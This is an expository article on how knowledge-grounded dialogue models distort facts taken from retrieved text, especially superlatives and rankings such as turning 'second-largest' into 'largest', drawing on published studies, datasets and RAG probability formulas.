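# How dialogue models distort facts they take from external knowledge

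## How a dialogue model uses outside knowledge, and what counts as an error

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a language model receives outside text, or facts from a database, and bases its replies on them. Examples include a web assistant that searches before answering and a help-desk bot that answers from a manual. The outside text is meant to keep replies true, and it usually helps, but a model can have the right sentence in its input and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a user asks how Ireland compares in size with its neighbours, and the system finds this sentence in an encyclopedia, "Ireland is the second-largest island of the British Isles." The model replies, "Ireland is the largest island of the British Isles." The reply is fluent, on topic and almost identical to the source, but the model dropped the word "second", which made the reply false because Great Britain is more than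 twice Ireland's size.

### From question to reply

A knowledge snippet is the sentence or passage a model receives for one reply. Finding and using the snippet takes five steps, and each step can introduce a different kind of mistake.

The system first forms a search query. It often can't use the user's last message alone, since a question like "Is it bigger than the others?" doesn't name the island. *ChatPLUG* (2023) describes a chatbot in which a separate module rewrites the whole conversation as a query. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, trained a network for the same job on queries that people had typed. A vague query makes every later step worse, and newer systems still produce them. In an example from *AgentIR* (2026), a search agent on its eighth turn issues the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric" and gets generic, irrelevant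 results.

The next step is retrieval, in which a component called the retriever searches a collection and returns passages relevant to the conversation. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) describes a common design, in which a network turns the conversation x into a vector q(x) and each passage z into a vector d(z). The system scores each passage by the dot product q(x)·d(z) and keeps the few that score highest. The score measures relevance, not whether a passage is true or up to date. Passages that are close to the right one but don't contain the needed fact also score well. For example, a sentence that ranks Ireland second in Europe by population shares many words with the sentence the user needs. Retrieval is harder in dialogue than in ordinary question answering because the input is longer and the system needs material to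 carry a conversation rather than a single fact.

Then the system picks a snippet from what came back. In the design of Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, one network runs three times: it writes the query, copies out the relevant sentence or sentences, and writes the reply. The middle run needs no new wording, so all its difficulty lies in choosing. The typical mistake is a true sentence that doesn't answer the question. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018), in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, tested how often a model picked the same sentence as a human who had the same conversation in front of them. Their best model managed about one time in four, against 2.7% for random choice on familiar topics. (Other sentences would often have served just as well, so the figure makes the models look worse than they were.)

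In the fourth step the generator, the language model that writes the reply, reads the conversation and the snippet. For each position m in the reply it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

p(yₘ | x, z, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here z is the snippet and y₁ to yₘ₋₁ are the tokens so far. The expression does not force the output to agree with z. Other influences also shape the output, including parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without a source. Komeili and colleagues note that models have trouble choosing between the snippet and parametric memory. A generator can also combine parts of several documents into one false statement, or ignore the snippet and produce a bland response.

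Decoding, the last step, picks words from those probabilities. Some systems use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial sentences and extends them. Others draw tokens at random in proportion to their probability. If the generator assigns 90% to "second" and 10% to "largest" after "Ireland is the", plain random drawing will produce the false reply about one time in ten, even though the correct word is far more probable.

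*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for identifying which step caused an error, using a list of the passages known to contain the answer. If more than half of them reached the generator and the answer is still wrong, it is a generator error. If the retriever found such a passage but the reranker, a component that sorts and filters the results, discarded it, it is a reranker error. By this rule, the Ireland reply is a generator error. The rule does not separate generation from decoding, which requires examining the probabilities themselves.

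### Faithful and factually correct

A reply can go wrong by departing from its source or by departing from the facts. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, define the relation to the source formally. Let H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁) be the conversation so far and K = (k₁, …, kⱼ) the knowledge available at turn n. The reply uₙ is faithful to K if and only if some non-empty subset Γ of K entails it:

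Γ ⊨ uₙ

Γ entails uₙ if uₙ cannot be false when every member of Γ is true. A reply may therefore rest on several facts, but it must rest on at least one. The Ireland reply fails this test because the snippet is true and the reply is false.

The history h appears in the set-up but is not used in the condition. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) includes it, defining a reply r as faithful if the document d and the history h together entail it (d, h ⊨ r). This matters in ordinary conversation. If a user mentions having just landed in Ireland, the reply "You're on the second-largest of the British Isles" depends on both the document and the user's remark. But if a user says that Ireland is the largest of the British Isles, h alone entails a reply that repeats the mistake. The history also now contradicts d, and in classical logic a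 contradiction entails everything. The joint definition therefore works only if someone first sets aside whatever in the history conflicts with the document.

A reply is factually correct if it is true of the world, whatever the snippet contains. A reply can therefore be faithful to the snippet but false, or true but unsupported by the snippet.

| | Factually correct | Factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
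| Faithful | Snippet: Ireland is the second-largest island of the British Isles. Reply: "Ireland is the second-largest of the British Isles." | Snippet, from an old copy of Wikipedia: Thierry Henry manages the football club Monaco. Reply: "He is the current manager of French club Monaco." He had since left. |
| Unfaithful | Snippet: Ireland is the second-largest island of the British Isles. Reply: "Ireland is the third-largest island in Europe." This is true, but the snippet does not mention Europe. | Snippet: Ireland is the second-largest island of the British Isles. Reply: "Ireland is the largest of the British Isles." |

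The Monaco reply is a real output from the 2021 experiments of Shuster and colleagues. The generator repeated what it received, but the collection was out of date, so the reply was faithful to its source but wrong. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) presents as a theorem that faithful replies are necessarily factual. The theorem requires every retrieved passage to be true, and ordinary sources don't stay accurate for long.

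Papers define their terms differently. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, note that some researchers use the source as the standard of fact, which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. The meaning of "hallucination" also varies. In the 2021 experiments, Shuster and colleagues asked raters whether some of the output was factually incorrect. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, count anything that can't be verified from the snippet as a hallucination, even if it is true. The remark about Europe in the table is a hallucination by Dziri and colleagues' definition but not by Shuster and colleagues', so any comparison of percentages from the two studies needs to note this difference.

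### Altered facts and unsupported additions

Unfaithful content is either an altered fact, which contradicts the source, or an unsupported addition, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The literature calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, respectively. In their survey, Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a conversation about tennis, where the source snippet lists the "Big Four" of men's singles as Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray. They classify the reply "I like Roger Nadal the most!", which combines two of the names, as an altered fact. Another reply picks Djokovic and adds that he has been among the world's top ten singles players, which is an unsupported addition because the snippet doesn't mention a top ten.

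"Roger Nadal" is a slightly unclear case. Strictly, a list of four players does not rule out that someone called Roger Nadal exists, so the reply might be called unsupported. It counts as a contradiction because any reader takes the name as a botched reference to one of the four. The survey's hotel example is clearer. The input is a database record that gives the Pickwick Hotel a moderate price range. A reply that puts the hotel in a high price range alters a fact, and one that places it in San Diego adds information. Like the Ireland error, the price error has the right entity and the right scale but the wrong position on that scale.

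Ji and colleagues note that information a model adds beyond its source may be true, and can then make a reply more useful. They say most researchers still treat such additions with caution because nobody can check them against the source.

### Opinions and small talk

Ji and colleagues observe that dialogue tolerates more unsupported content than summarization does, because a dialogue system should be engaging as well as accurate. For example, a reply may express the speaker's feelings, which readers don't expect in a summary. Researchers disagree about how much more unsupported content dialogue should tolerate.

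Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, define hallucination strictly, as any information that the documents neither state nor allow a reader to infer. This includes opinions and invented personal traits, such as a bot's "I love dogs, too!", because they are concerned with systems meant to inform. Dziri and colleagues apply the same standard in their study of the datasets, but put replies with no factual content, like "Sounds good", in a separate "generic" class. By that standard, more than 60% of the human-written replies in the three standard datasets contain something unsupported. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, however, calls strict faithfulness overly restrictive because it makes replies less varied and bars a model from using correct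 facts from its parametric memory.

An example from *FaithDial* shows why the formal definition is hard to apply. A user who would love to surf but fears sharks asks, "Do you surf?" The snippet is a definition of surfing. In the original reply, a human claimed to love surfing. The *FaithDial* editors replaced it with a reply in which the speaker explains that it is only a virtual bot, sympathizes about the sharks and gives a fact from the snippet. The edit is sensible, but a definition of surfing doesn't entail that the speaker is a bot or that the speaker surfs. It also doesn't entail an admission of ignorance, which Dziri and colleagues require when K contains no answer, or a follow-up question, which is neither true nor false. So the formal definition can sensibly apply only to the factual claims in a reply, and someone has to decide which parts those are.

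Nearly all of this disagreement is about additions. A reply that turns "second-largest" into "largest" is an error on everyone's definition.

### The three standard datasets

Much of the research from 2018 to 2023 relies on three collections of English conversations between paid crowdworkers.

For Wizard of Wikipedia, Dinan and colleagues paired a "wizard" with an "apprentice", who played a curious learner and saw no source text. The wizard saw passages retrieved from Wikipedia: the opening paragraphs of the seven articles that best matched the last two turns, and the first ten sentences of the article on the starting topic. Before replying, the wizard selected the one sentence the reply would use, or an option for using none. Dinan and colleagues told wizards not to parrot the text and to present it in a fun and engaging way, which partly explains the opinions in the replies. Rashkin and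 colleagues found that 44% of the wizards' training replies were in the first person. The dataset has 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

CMU-DoG, introduced in *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018), is narrower, with 4,112 conversations about 30 films. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker could see the document, and that worker tried to persuade the other to watch or skip the film. In the other 1,984, both workers saw the document and discussed it. Each document had four sections, which appeared one after another as the chat went on. The first gave basic information, including ratings and critics' responses, and the other three described key scenes in paragraphs that averaged 143 words.

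*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2019) dropped the fixed roles and describes about 11,000 conversations across eight broad topics and 300 popular entities. Each worker had a reading set drawn from Wikipedia introductions, "fun facts" from Reddit and, in most set-ups, a Washington Post article. Partners sometimes had the same material, and sometimes each had something the other lacked. After every message, the workers marked which section they had used, and "Personal Knowledge" was one of the choices.

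Dziri and colleagues put the length of the snippets at 27 words for Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 for CMU-DoG and 300 for Topical-Chat. A rater can check a reply against 27 words in seconds, but when the snippet has 300 words and the label points only to a section, it is less clear what the reply was supposed to be faithful to. The Topical-Chat baseline models avoided this problem by using whichever sentence best matched the words of the human's actual reply, which is impossible when no human reply exists.

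Because the wizard's click records which sentence the human chose, researchers can also give a model that same sentence, as Rashkin and colleagues did. Any altered fact must then come from generation or decoding. If researchers instead withhold the sentence and make the system search all of Wikipedia, as Shuster and colleagues did in 2021, the error may come from any step.

### From fine-tuned chatbots to assistants that search

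The chatbots of those years were small by current standards, and researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further) on conversations like these. One Topical-Chat baseline had two layers. The 2022 system with the three runs, which was among the more elaborate, had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A typical system searched once per reply, if it searched at all. Human wizards behaved much the same way when Komeili and colleagues gave them a live search engine, averaging 1.19 queries on each turn where they searched.

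Current assistants can repeat the loop many times. *SAGE* (2026) describes an agent that at each step reasons, issues a sub-query to retrieve documents, or answers from all the documents retrieved so far. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that research agents, including products from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, increasingly follow the same cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. *ITER* (2026) points out that each new query builds on the search so far. If the model misreads an island's rank early on, its later searches can therefore be about the wrong island.

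K has also grown from one sentence to many web pages, which weakens the formal definition. Under the *FaithDial* condition, a reply needs support from only some subset of K. If thirty pages list Ireland as second largest and one wrongly lists it as largest, a reply that calls it the largest still counts as faithful because one page supports it.

The task has hardly changed since 2018. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) instructs its search agent to "base your answer solely on the retrieved evidence documents" and use no prior knowledge. Zhou and colleagues gave their crowdworkers almost the same rule in 2018. The workers could use anything in the document, but no personal knowledge that was missing from it. The 2026 agent must also cite a document at the end of its sentences, so readers know where to check a claim they doubt.

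## Why superlatives and rankings break so easily

Some sentences stay true even when a model gets a detail wrong. If a snippet reads "Ireland is one of the British Isles" and the model replaces "Ireland" with "the Isle of Man", the reply is about the wrong island but is still true. The same swap in "Ireland is the second-largest of the British Isles" makes the sentence false, because only one island can hold that rank. Several other small changes would also make it false.

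### What a ranked claim means

"Second-largest" places one thing within a group, called the comparison set. The other parts of the claim are the entity, its rank, the dimension (here, area) and the time. Entity x is the n-th largest in comparison set C on dimension d at time t if and only if x belongs to C and exactly n − 1 members of C exceed it:

x ∈ C and |{y ∈ C : d(y, t) > d(x, t)}| = n − 1

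Here d(y, t) is the value of y on the dimension at time t, and the vertical bars denote the number of members that meet the condition. For Ireland n is 2, because only Great Britain exceeds it. "Largest" means n = 1, where nothing exceeds x, and "smallest" works the same way with the inequality reversed.

The table changes one part of the Ireland sentence at a time.

| Part changed | New sentence | Result |
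|---|---|---|
| Entity | Great Britain is the second-largest island of the British Isles. | False: it is the largest. |
| Rank | Ireland is the largest island of the British Isles. | False: Great Britain is larger. |
| Dimension | Ireland is the second most populous island of the British Isles. | True, but the snippet does not support it. |
| Comparison set | Ireland is the second-largest island in Europe. | False: Great Britain and Iceland are both larger. |
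| Time | Ten thousand years ago, Ireland was the second-largest island of the British Isles. | False: land still connected Great Britain to the continent, so it was not an island. |

In a fixed comparison set without ties, each rank belongs to one member and each member has one rank, so changing only the entity or only the rank makes a true sentence false. For example, only one of the thousands of islands in the British Isles is the largest.

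Changing the dimension, comparison set or time can leave a superlative or ranking true or make it false, depending on facts that the snippet doesn't contain. The population sentence is true only because Great Britain and Ireland happen to come first and second in population as well as in area. Someone checking it against the snippet would still call it an unsupported addition. The areas of islands hardly change, but tennis rankings change weekly, so a sentence about the top players can go out of date within days.

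The false versions also look very much like the true one. Replacing "second-largest" with "largest" changes one word in nine, so scores based on word overlap tend to miss the error.

### Which rewordings are safe

A dialogue model usually shortens its snippet or rephrases it to suit the question, so we need to know which changes keep a ranked claim true. If g members of C are larger than x, then x has rank g + 1. Removing other members from C can lower g but can't raise it, while adding members can raise g but can't lower it. The results in this table follow directly.

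| Claim about x | Condition | Narrower set that still contains x | Wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | g = 0 | Stays true | May become false |
| The second-largest | g = 1 | May become false | May become false |
| One of the ten largest | g ≤ 9 | Stays true | May become false |
| Not the largest | g ≥ 1 | May become false | Stays true |

Great Britain is the largest island in Europe, so it must also be the largest of the British Isles, but that doesn't make it the largest in the world, which is Greenland. An exact rank below first can change when the set is narrowed as well as when it is widened, because it shifts by the number of larger members that leave or enter. Iceland is the second-largest island in Europe, but it is the largest if you leave out the British Isles. Ireland is second in the British Isles but third in Europe, because Iceland is also larger.

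A cautious model can therefore make a weaker claim. "One of the largest" has no fixed cut-off, but any sensible one among thousands of islands would include the second-largest, so the snippet supports "Ireland is one of the largest of the British Isles". It also supports "Ireland is at best the second-largest island in Europe", given that the British Isles are in Europe. These rewordings lose information, though. A user who wants to know whether any island is bigger can't tell from "one of the largest". The reverse inference also fails, because a snippet that contains only "one of the largest" doesn't support "the largest" or "the second-largest".

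In conversation, the riskiest rewording is to leave out the comparison set. People often do this because the listener can usually fill it in. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Knowledgeable to Ground Open Domain Dialogues?* (Zhao, Wu and Xu, 2020) includes a conversation in which one speaker describes Ireland as the second most populous island in Europe. Suppose a model is given that sentence as its snippet and replies, "It's the second most populous island." The reply is fine if the user has just asked about Europe, but badly wrong if the user has been asking about islands around the world, since Java, Honshu and Great Britain all have far more people. A checker that sees only the snippet and the reply can't distinguish these cases, because the wording is the same in both.

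### Recovering a comparison set that nobody stated

*Superlatives in Context* (Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of this problem. For its dataset, SuperSem, annotators wrote out the full meaning of each superlative, including what the sentence leaves unsaid.

One example is "After Spanish, Creole is the second most-spoken language." The preceding text concerns Haitians and their descendants in Cuba, so the comparison set is the languages spoken in Cuba, but a reader couldn't tell that from the sentence alone. The annotation scheme records the target (Creole), the comparison set and the property that the superlative measures. It also records the orientation (most or least), the rank, which is 1 unless the text gives another, and any stated amount. An "implicit" label marks superlatives whose meaning depends on something implied or outside the sentence. An "anchor"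 marks which element of the comparison set the superlative is about, which matters when the set involves an event. If Tom goes fishing with friends and catches the largest fish, the comparison set is the fish that the group caught that day. About a third of the superlatives in the dataset depend on an event in this way.

SuperSem contains 3,146 superlatives from Wikipedia, news, novels, Amazon reviews and two collections of dialogue. About 42% are labelled implicit, but the share is 30% in the Wikipedia sentences and 56% in the dialogues. A model that turns an encyclopedia entry into a chat reply is therefore moving from writing that usually spells out the comparison to writing that usually doesn't. The gap is approximate, because annotators found the label hard to apply. In a final check of 30 examples, they agreed on it 73% of the time, for a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is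 perfect).

Pyatkin and colleagues then tested two models. They fine-tuned T5-3B, a text-to-text model with 3 billion parameters, to fill in the slots. It reproduced the annotated comparison set exactly in 25% of cases when given only the sentence, and in 31% when also given the surrounding text. Human annotators matched each other exactly only 33% of the time, and their mismatches often came from listing the same elements in a different order or including an extra "the". Exact matching is therefore too strict to show how much the model understood.

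The results for GPT-4 are more informative because people judged its answers. Pyatkin and colleagues asked it, in ordinary language, what the superlative was comparing with what. Its accuracy on the comparison set was:

| What GPT-4 saw | Superlatives tested | Comparison set correct |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | All | 77.9% |
| The sentence alone | Implicit only | 69.7% |
| The whole paragraph | Implicit only | 62.9% |

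More context probably lowered the score because the paragraph adds restrictions that a correct answer has to include. In one book review, the reviewer loves Mona the most of all the characters, "excluding the main ones". GPT-4 answered that the comparison was with all other characters. This wider claim could easily be false, since the reviewer may love one of the main characters more. When GPT-4 had to produce the formal annotation after seeing three examples, its accuracy fell to 32.6%. Most of those errors came from omitting elements of the context, such as a place or a time.

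For 16% of the test sentences, GPT-4 either found no direct comparison or described some other relation in the sentence. Pyatkin and colleagues also tested T5 on 20 ambiguous sentences, many of them from the linguistics literature, with added context that favoured one reading. One sentence is about John putting the tallest plant on the table. T5 always recognized when the context pointed to a plain comparison, but it recognized comparisons that depend on an event only 87% of the time.

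GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are best treated as historical. The study's scheme records rank, but Pyatkin and colleagues report no accuracy for that slot, so their results don't show how often a model reads "second-largest" as "largest". The tests also cover only reading, and a model might understand a comparison set but still leave it out of its reply.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries written by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for conclusions that had become broader, for example where a result about some patients became a result about patients in general, or where a past-tense finding moved into the present. Superlatives can be distorted in similar ways, when the comparison set widens or the time changes. Three of the models, DeepSeek,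 ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The Claude models overgeneralized least. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies increased overgeneralization on average. The study didn't measure superlatives directly, but it shows that models often drop limits on scope even when they have the source text.

Sometimes the user leaves the comparison vague. *Generative Product Recommendations for Implicit Superlative Queries* (2025) deals with shoppers who want the best product without saying what would make it best. A language model that ranked all the candidates together did better than a keyword search or a model that scored products one by one. With lists of 100 or 200 products, the gains over keyword search were sometimes modest, which the study attributes to ambiguity and the amount of world knowledge involved. Unlike a search box,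 a dialogue system can ask what the user means by "best".

### What the published examples show

Researchers have published several examples of superlatives and ranks in model replies, but not all of them are clear cases of distortion. Some involve no snippet of external knowledge, and some aren't false.

Ji and colleagues' example of an unsupported addition, the "top ten" reply about Novak Djokovic, comes from *Rome was built in 1776* (Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021). The snippet for the reply was the sentence about tennis's "Big Four". That nickname gives no rank, so "top ten" is an addition. It would have been a safe rewording if the snippet had described the four as the highest-ranked players in the world. The added claim is true, as Djokovic has been number one. Santhanam and colleagues label the reply both "factually consistent" and "hallucinated", and note that hallucinated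 content may still be correct. They don't indicate whether a model or a person wrote the reply.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, report a much worse reply: "Leonardo DiCaprio is probably the most well-known classical music composer." DiCaprio isn't a composer, so he doesn't belong in the ranking at all. The model, BART, was working from parametric memory, with no snippet to contradict. Sun and colleagues classify the reply as extrinsic hallucination, but unlike most of the literature, they use that term for irrelevant or out-of-context replies. They put 6.5% of the 200 replies they examined in the same subgroup, "confusion of similar knowledge", but that figure covers every kind of mix-up, not just false superlatives.

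The improved model from Sun and colleagues, which also works without snippets, made a subtler error in a chat about paramedics. It called the Winnipeg Fire Department one of the largest fire departments in the world, a reply they mark as non-factual. Saying "one of the largest" rather than "the largest" didn't make the claim accurate, because the comparison set was far too wide. The user had just remarked on how long ago the department began and hadn't asked about size.

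The conversation in Zhao and colleagues' paper contains two correct island rankings for Ireland, second in the British Isles by area and second in Europe by population. Both appear in the earlier turns that the model received as input, though they are easy to mistake for its output. Zhao and colleagues had withheld the snippets to see what models could produce from memory. Asked about Brexit, the model replied that Ireland had been one of the fastest-growing economies just before the 2008 financial crisis, and Zhao and colleagues list this reply among the good cases.

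The real rank error in that paper concerns Baton Rouge. A user asks whether it is a nice place to live or visit, and a fine-tuned version of DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, replies, "It's the 32nd largest metropolitan area." Zhao and colleagues mark the number as wrong. The reply also doesn't specify which metropolitan areas are being compared. A reader will probably assume those in the United States, but Baton Rouge must rank 32nd in some group, so no one can check the claim without first deciding which group to use.

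In each of these examples, a model recalled a rank wrongly or someone added one without support. Those errors matter too, but in none of them did a model change a correct rank from a snippet, so they are weak evidence about how often "second-largest" becomes "largest" when a model uses a snippet in its reply.

### Has anyone counted these errors?

No study of knowledge-grounded dialogue appears to count superlative or rank errors separately, so their rate in dialogue is unknown. This is partly because most papers on hallucination give a single error rate for all types of error, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds. Even fairly detailed schemes can spread rank errors across several categories. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in scientific peer reviews, sorts errors into nine broad categories, with none for ranks. If a review called a paper's second-best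 method the best, the error could fall under "Number", "Hyperbole" or "Overgeneralization".

The closest recent count comes from medicine. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) breaks down 59 expert-confirmed hallucinations in answers based on European heart guidelines. Of these, 42.4% were wrong numerical thresholds, and 13.6% (eight cases) gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence. Those grades form a short ordered scale, so the mistake resembles a wrong rank. Invented attributions were the rarest type, at 10.2%. These percentages are shares of the confirmed errors, not of all answers, and eight cases is a very small sample.

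*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) contains a more direct test of "second". The team removed faulty questions from 15 older benchmarks so that any remaining error would be the model's own, and found a systematic error among those that remained. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several leading models of January 2025 answered with the first event more than 85% of the time. The questions concerned order in time rather than size, and they weren't part of a conversation.

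Other studies measure a harder task, where no source states the rank and the model has to work it out. By the definition above, that requires a value for every member of the comparison set that might exceed x. Systems that search step by step can lose some of those members along the way. In an example from *Beyond Chains* (2025), which tests question answering over a database of facts, a comparison required the system to keep Italy, Lazio and the Province of Rome in play, but a chain of single steps kept only Italy. In one test on 1,000 questions, the study reports these accuracies for two ways of giving the model the retrieved facts:

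| Form of the facts | All questions | Comparative | Superlative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 63.4% | 30.0% | 41.0% |
| Database triples | 66.8% | 34.0% | 35.9% |

Models show a similar weakness when they answer questions about collections of social media posts. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that they do well when they only have to say whether something is present. On comparison questions, however, closed models had F1 scores of about 0.55, and open-weight models scored between 0.49 and 0.53. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

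Language models also have more trouble verifying numerical claims than other kinds, according to recent work cited in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a fact-checking competition. Models do better when they have the whole comparison set and time to work through it. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), Qwen3-32B judged claims about Wikipedia tables correctly 64.1% of the time when it answered straight away and 84.5% when it reasoned step by step. The test includes many kinds of claims, so these figures don't isolate rankings either.

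One large study, however, suggests that a superlative alone doesn't make a wrong answer more likely. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each of 369,837 questions from standard datasets, and rated a question riskier the more of those answers were wrong. Questions with a superlative had slightly lower odds of falling into a riskier category, other features being equal (odds ratio 0.90). Lack of specificity raised the odds most (odds ratio 2.38). A question like "Which island is the largest?", with no hint of which islands the user has in mind, would presumably count as unspecific, but because of the missing comparison set rather than the superlative.

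## How a generator can turn correct text into a false sentence

Suppose the search has found the correct sentence about Ireland and put it in the generator's input. The generator still has to produce "second" by predicting the next word, as it does for the rest of the reply, because it has no separate step that looks up the rank and copies it.

### A familiar phrase against the supplied one

For each prediction, the generator first computes a score uₗ for every token l in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

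p(l) = exp(uₗ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ)

The probabilities are normalized over the whole vocabulary, so they depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a reply has reached "Ireland is the" and the only realistic continuations are "second" and "largest". If "second" scores 1.73 points higher, it gets a probability of 0.85 and "largest" gets 0.15. The snippet raises the score of "second". Parametric memory probably raises the score of "largest", since people write about the largest member of a group more often than about the second-largest. The two effects can't be separated in the final scores. If memory added another 1.73 points to "largest", the two words would be equally likely, even though the snippet hadn't changed.

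Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, saw a generator switch from a document to its memory partway through a phrase. Their system was writing a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway from several retrieved documents, and they measured how much each document contributed to each word. One document dominated at the word "Sun", but no document stood out for the rest of the title *The Sun Also Rises*. When they gave the same kind of generator the words "The Sun" without any documents, it completed the title from memory. The title was correct in this case, but a generator that has written "the largest island in the" could also finish the phrase from memory, whatever the snippet contains.

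A rare fact is especially vulnerable when it differs from a common one by a single word. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained language models from scratch on artificial pairs of facts. In each pair, m training examples led from one prompt to a common answer, and a smaller number, n, led from a nearly identical prompt to a rare answer. An error meant giving the common answer to the rare prompt. Zhang and colleagues divided the rate of these errors by the rate at which the model answered the common prompt correctly. The result, R, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of two ratios:

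R(P) = α log(P / P₀), where P = m / n

R(L) = β log(L / L₀), where L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens

Here α, β, P₀ and L₀ are constants. P is how many times more often the common fact appeared, and L grows as the distinguishing words make up less of the prompt. In "Which is the second largest island of the British Isles?", only "second" separates the question from the one about the largest island. If each word is one token, L is 10. A model that ignores "second" will answer "Great Britain".

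R also rose with model size. The facts in these experiments came from training rather than from a snippet, so the law doesn't predict how often a model will omit the word "second" when it appears in a snippet. But the law would fit the error that Vendrow and colleagues found, where models asked which event happened second often named the first.

Evidence from ordinary questions is weaker. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that in roughly 40% to 70% of wrong answers, the model named something more popular than the correct answer. If popularity had no effect, the figure should be about half, so only the upper end of that range suggests a bias towards popular names.

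### Splicing two true passages

A generator can also produce a falsehood from two passages that are both correct. Lewis and colleagues proposed two ways to combine passages, and their formulas show how this can happen. The retriever gives each passage z a weight p(z | x), where x is the input. Under the first method, RAG-Sequence, the generator works out the probability of the whole reply y for each passage separately, and only then averages:

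p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Under the second, RAG-Token, it averages over the passages at every token and then multiplies the averages:

p(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_z p(z | x) p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Swapping the sum and the product makes a large difference. In an invented example, passage A, with weight 0.6, ranks Ireland second in the British Isles, and passage B, with weight 0.4, ranks it third in Europe. The generator has to fill in a rank and a region. Given A, it assigns probability 0.9 to "second" and 0.1 to "Europe". Given B, it assigns 0.05 to "second" and 0.8 to "Europe".

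Token mixing gives "second" a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, and "Europe" a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. The false reply "second-largest in Europe" therefore gets 0.56 × 0.38 = 0.21. Under sequence mixing it gets 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.07, because neither passage on its own makes that combination likely. If "third" and "British Isles" are the only alternatives, the four possible replies come out like this:

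| Reply | True? | Token mixing | Sequence mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of the British Isles | Yes | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Third-largest in Europe | Yes | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Second-largest in Europe | No | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Third-largest of the British Isles | No | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Token mixing assigns nearly half of the probability to false replies, compared with a fifth for sequence mixing. Token mixing even makes "second-largest in Europe" more likely than the true "third-largest in Europe".

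The methods also search for a reply differently. RAG-Token can use ordinary beam search on the averaged probabilities. RAG-Sequence must run a separate beam search for each passage and then score the candidates across all passages. If each search keeps only its best sentence, the candidates are "second-largest of the British Isles" from A and "third-largest in Europe" from B, so the spliced sentences are never considered.

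Lewis and colleagues found that models using token mixing wrote better quiz clues, which often join two facts from different documents. But Shuster and colleagues later found that these models were more prone to hallucination in dialogue.

This example is simpler than real models. It keeps the chance of "Europe" the same whether the reply has just used "second" or "third", whereas the formulas let each word depend on the words before it. Some systems also don't average over passages. Fusion-in-Decoder, one of the designs that Shuster and colleagues tested, encodes each passage separately and then draws on all of them at once as it writes. Many current assistants put all the passages into one long input. The example therefore shows that splicing can happen with correct sources and sensible probabilities, but not how often it happens.

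### Keeping each rank with its island

When several passages share one input, the model has to track which rank belongs to which island. Researchers call this binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied it with lists of people and the things they love. In one list, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In a second list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann.

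They ran a model on both and copied its internal state from just before the answer in the second run into the first. The answer then depends on what that state contained. If it held a position in the list, here the second, the model should answer "jam". If it held the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", and if it held a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie".

All three mattered. Position controlled the answer for items at the start and end of a list of 20, but for items in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers were items close to the right position. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

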